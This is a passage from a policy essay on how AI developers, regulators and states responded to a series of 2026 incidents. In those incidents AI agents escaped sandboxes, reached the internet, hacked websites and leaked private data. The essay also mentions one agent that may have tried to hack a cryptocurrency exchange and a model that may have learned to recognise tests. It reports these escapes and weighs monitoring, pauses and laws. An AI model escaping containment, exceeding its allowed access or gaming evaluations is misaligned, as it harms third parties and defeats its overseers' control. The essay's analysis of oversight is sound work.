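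OpenAI had another reason to slow down, because early tests suggested that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might qualify, and it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It also slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This goes beyond muddling through because an if-then commitment changed what the company did.

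But the commitment was already about to change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The existing version let OpenAI's leadership reject its safety group's advice. In it, OpenAI also wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected to that line. OpenAI says it is extending the framework, and its conduct in August was stricter than before. Still, a company that rewrites a threshold as it reaches it may be learning from experience or making room for its next product, and outsiders can only tell which by comparing the old rules with the new.

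OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers in early September. It was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since its August improvements, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). The company paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

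| Condition | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody sees the harm** | About eight weeks after staff first saw warning signs | The same day, through monitoring |
| **Somebody traces the cause** | Full report five weeks after the alert | Report within a week, blaming a gap in network restrictions |
| **Somebody can act** | Yes, with a two-week pause | Yes, with an 11-day pause |
| **People can undo the step** | Partly, since agents had already taken private data | Mostly, since only queries are known to have got out |

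OpenAI got much faster at noticing escapes, but it hadn't stopped agents from looking for ways out or closed them all. The September incident was also smaller, so catching it quickly doesn't show that OpenAI would catch a large coordinated attack as fast. There may also have been more to the incident, because the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn reports that OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

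OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Expecting mistakes is consistent with Popper's approach, but both pauses followed an escape. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a wish, widely attributed to an OpenAI researcher, to pause next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

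The pauses also did little to slow progress. Together they lasted about 25 of the 122 days between the July alert and 18 November. Even if all progress had stopped on those days, a doubling time of four months would have lengthened only to about five, reducing growth over a year from eightfold to about fivefold. In practice the pauses covered only part of OpenAI's work, though OpenAI may have lost more time from the delay to its largest run.

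### One model held back, another released

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of correction because this time the company acted before customers got the model. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after the model fell short of its alignment standards. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and a related report on the site.

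This shows that a bad test result can stop a release at a company under heavy commercial pressure. But the underlying fault may remain, and GPT-6.2 Astra may just be better at recognising tests.

By November OpenAI no longer relied on the sandbox alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards from training to release. EconoTimes reports that teams of the company's own models now try to break out of its sandboxes, and that an emergency system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. OpenAI does not claim that escape is impossible. It now uses several layers of protection and deliberately tests for the failure it fears, which is closer to what Morone and Woodhouse recommended, although it built much of this only after that failure had happened.

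### Anthropic's promise and its pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but in June it called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August, after OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one.

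About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it too had halted some training for several weeks, because of two incidents that came to light in late July. The pause may already have been under way when the company praised its guardrails. Nolan reports that Anthropic also built a system to block escape attempts automatically, cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and had moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April.

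A careful developer has a reasonable argument for dropping a promise to pause alone. If it stops and its rivals don't, less careful companies will build the most capable models. Anthropic also showed that it could pause without having promised to. But when a pause is voluntary, rivals can't be sure that they can safely pause too, and the public can't know what would trigger the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

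On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They are unlikely to agree on a remedy, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of what Anthropic should do. In August, Anthropic had said that its commitment to scaling AI safely hadn't changed.

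OpenAI and Anthropic both support building a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, which neither can do alone. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build one. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the field would have to coordinate but that his company "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

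### Voluntary in name

The American government has acted more forcefully than its stated policy suggests. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded in October that the result was a licensing system in practice.

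Officials needed no new law for any of this, and they reversed the withdrawal in 19 days, which shows that governments can act at the speed of AI. But The Information, a technology news site, reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Incrementalism depends on a record of what each step was supposed to achieve. If outsiders don't know what made a model unacceptable or what made it acceptable again, other developers can't learn from the case, and courts or voters can't easily tell a good decision from a favour.

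Congress comes closer to drift. In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape and that Congress should pass something before it adjourned. Those bills have stalled. Legislators know about the incidents, so their inaction looks more like drift than ignorance. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. TechSpot points out that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week later. The threat may have had some influence, but the timing is weak evidence of that because OpenAI had begun its pause earlier.

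### States and Brussels

American states have done more of the ordinary legislative work.

| State | Main requirements for large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
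| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Each law is a limited step, and later states have added to the earlier laws. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states converge on a standard that Congress can eventually adopt. OpenAI supports all three laws. It also endorsed some other California bills that it had previously declined to back, citing what it called the recent jump in capabilities.

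The laws address some failures better than others. A reporting deadline starts only when a developer knows it has an incident. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet, but the people in charge of the response didn't understand what was happening until July. A 72-hour limit would not have helped them recognise the incident. Independent auditors might help by asking which tests ran without monitors, but Illinois won't require them until about 18 months after the governor signed its law. If capability doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time.

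California is also using older powers. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety and putting the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026) and that the company stonewalled state investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). By the state's count, OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026).

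No court has tested these claims yet. If the count is right, the public had been judging OpenAI's progress from about a third of the incidents, which would weaken any conclusion about whether the August repairs worked.

The European Commission may have the strongest formal powers, since it can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. But the AI Act has an exemption for research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped.

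The Hugging Face incident shows why the exemption matters. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law aimed at products on the market may not cover it. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data. The Commission therefore has a stronger case over those agents than over the internal model, which did most of the damage. European lawmakers assumed that research models stay in the laboratory when they wrote the exemption, and closing it would take new legislation.

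### Stated goals beside conduct

Developers do have goals. Pachocki lists three for OpenAI: getting through the next period of AI progress safely, spreading the benefits of science and growth, and giving everyone a personal AI. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

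*People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits that change over time and calls for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second proposal, which would stop a developer that couldn't show its safeguards were sufficient. The criticism is fairer when applied to the first, because a limit that moves as AI improves restrains nobody until somebody decides how far it may move and who can refuse to move it.

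OpenAI says it wants a future in which people remain in control, but it hasn't specified a stable arrangement to aim for or worked back from one. Its method is openly incremental. Lehane asks for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and says that no first step will be perfect, a position close to Lindblom's. He also says the company will slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough.

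OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports that last promise, since it twice stopped some work and held back a model. In September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The company described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an aspiration. It resumed work three days later. A developer that thinks it needs a rigorous argument for safety but continues without one is still muddling through.

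The implicit theory of victory is that each failure will be small enough to survive and clear enough for developers to learn how to prevent the next. Both conditions held in July and September. Hugging Face survived, and the agents left a readable record of their reasoning. Pachocki warns that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models, so developers can't assume the next failure will be as easy to reconstruct.

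### Who has a watchdog

Much of this is partisan mutual adjustment. Hugging Face published its findings, outside evaluators examined the agents, employees organised a letter, and states passed laws while the federal government hesitated. Companies adjusted in turn. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's and the EU's rules (OpenAI, 2026). These actions produced more correction than Congress did, although no central authority arranged them.

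Competition can also lead developers to loosen their commitments. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival does, and Anthropic's retreat from pausing alone was also a response to competition, at least in effect. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars. Investors want growth, and the government wants to stay ahead of China. This is the privileged position of business that Lindblom described in *Politics and Markets*. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules".

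Victims' protection depended heavily on their own resources. Hugging Face had engineers who could detect an intrusion and a chief executive whom journalists would quote, and it went public five days before OpenAI did. A German wiki forum that OpenAI's agents hijacked was in a weaker position, and OpenAI took weeks to disclose that incident, according to TechRadar. OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting such misalignment. ChatGPT users whose private images the agents leaked could not have detected the leak themselves.

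California's lawsuit gives some of these people an advocate, but it does less for people abroad. OpenAI's agents also affected government websites in Australia, and Australians have no vote in California or Washington and no frontier developer of their own to bargain with. Many other countries are in the same position and lack Australia's influence as an American ally. People in all these countries would share the consequences if a developer lost control of a more capable model, but they have no say in whether the developer resumes training after a pause.
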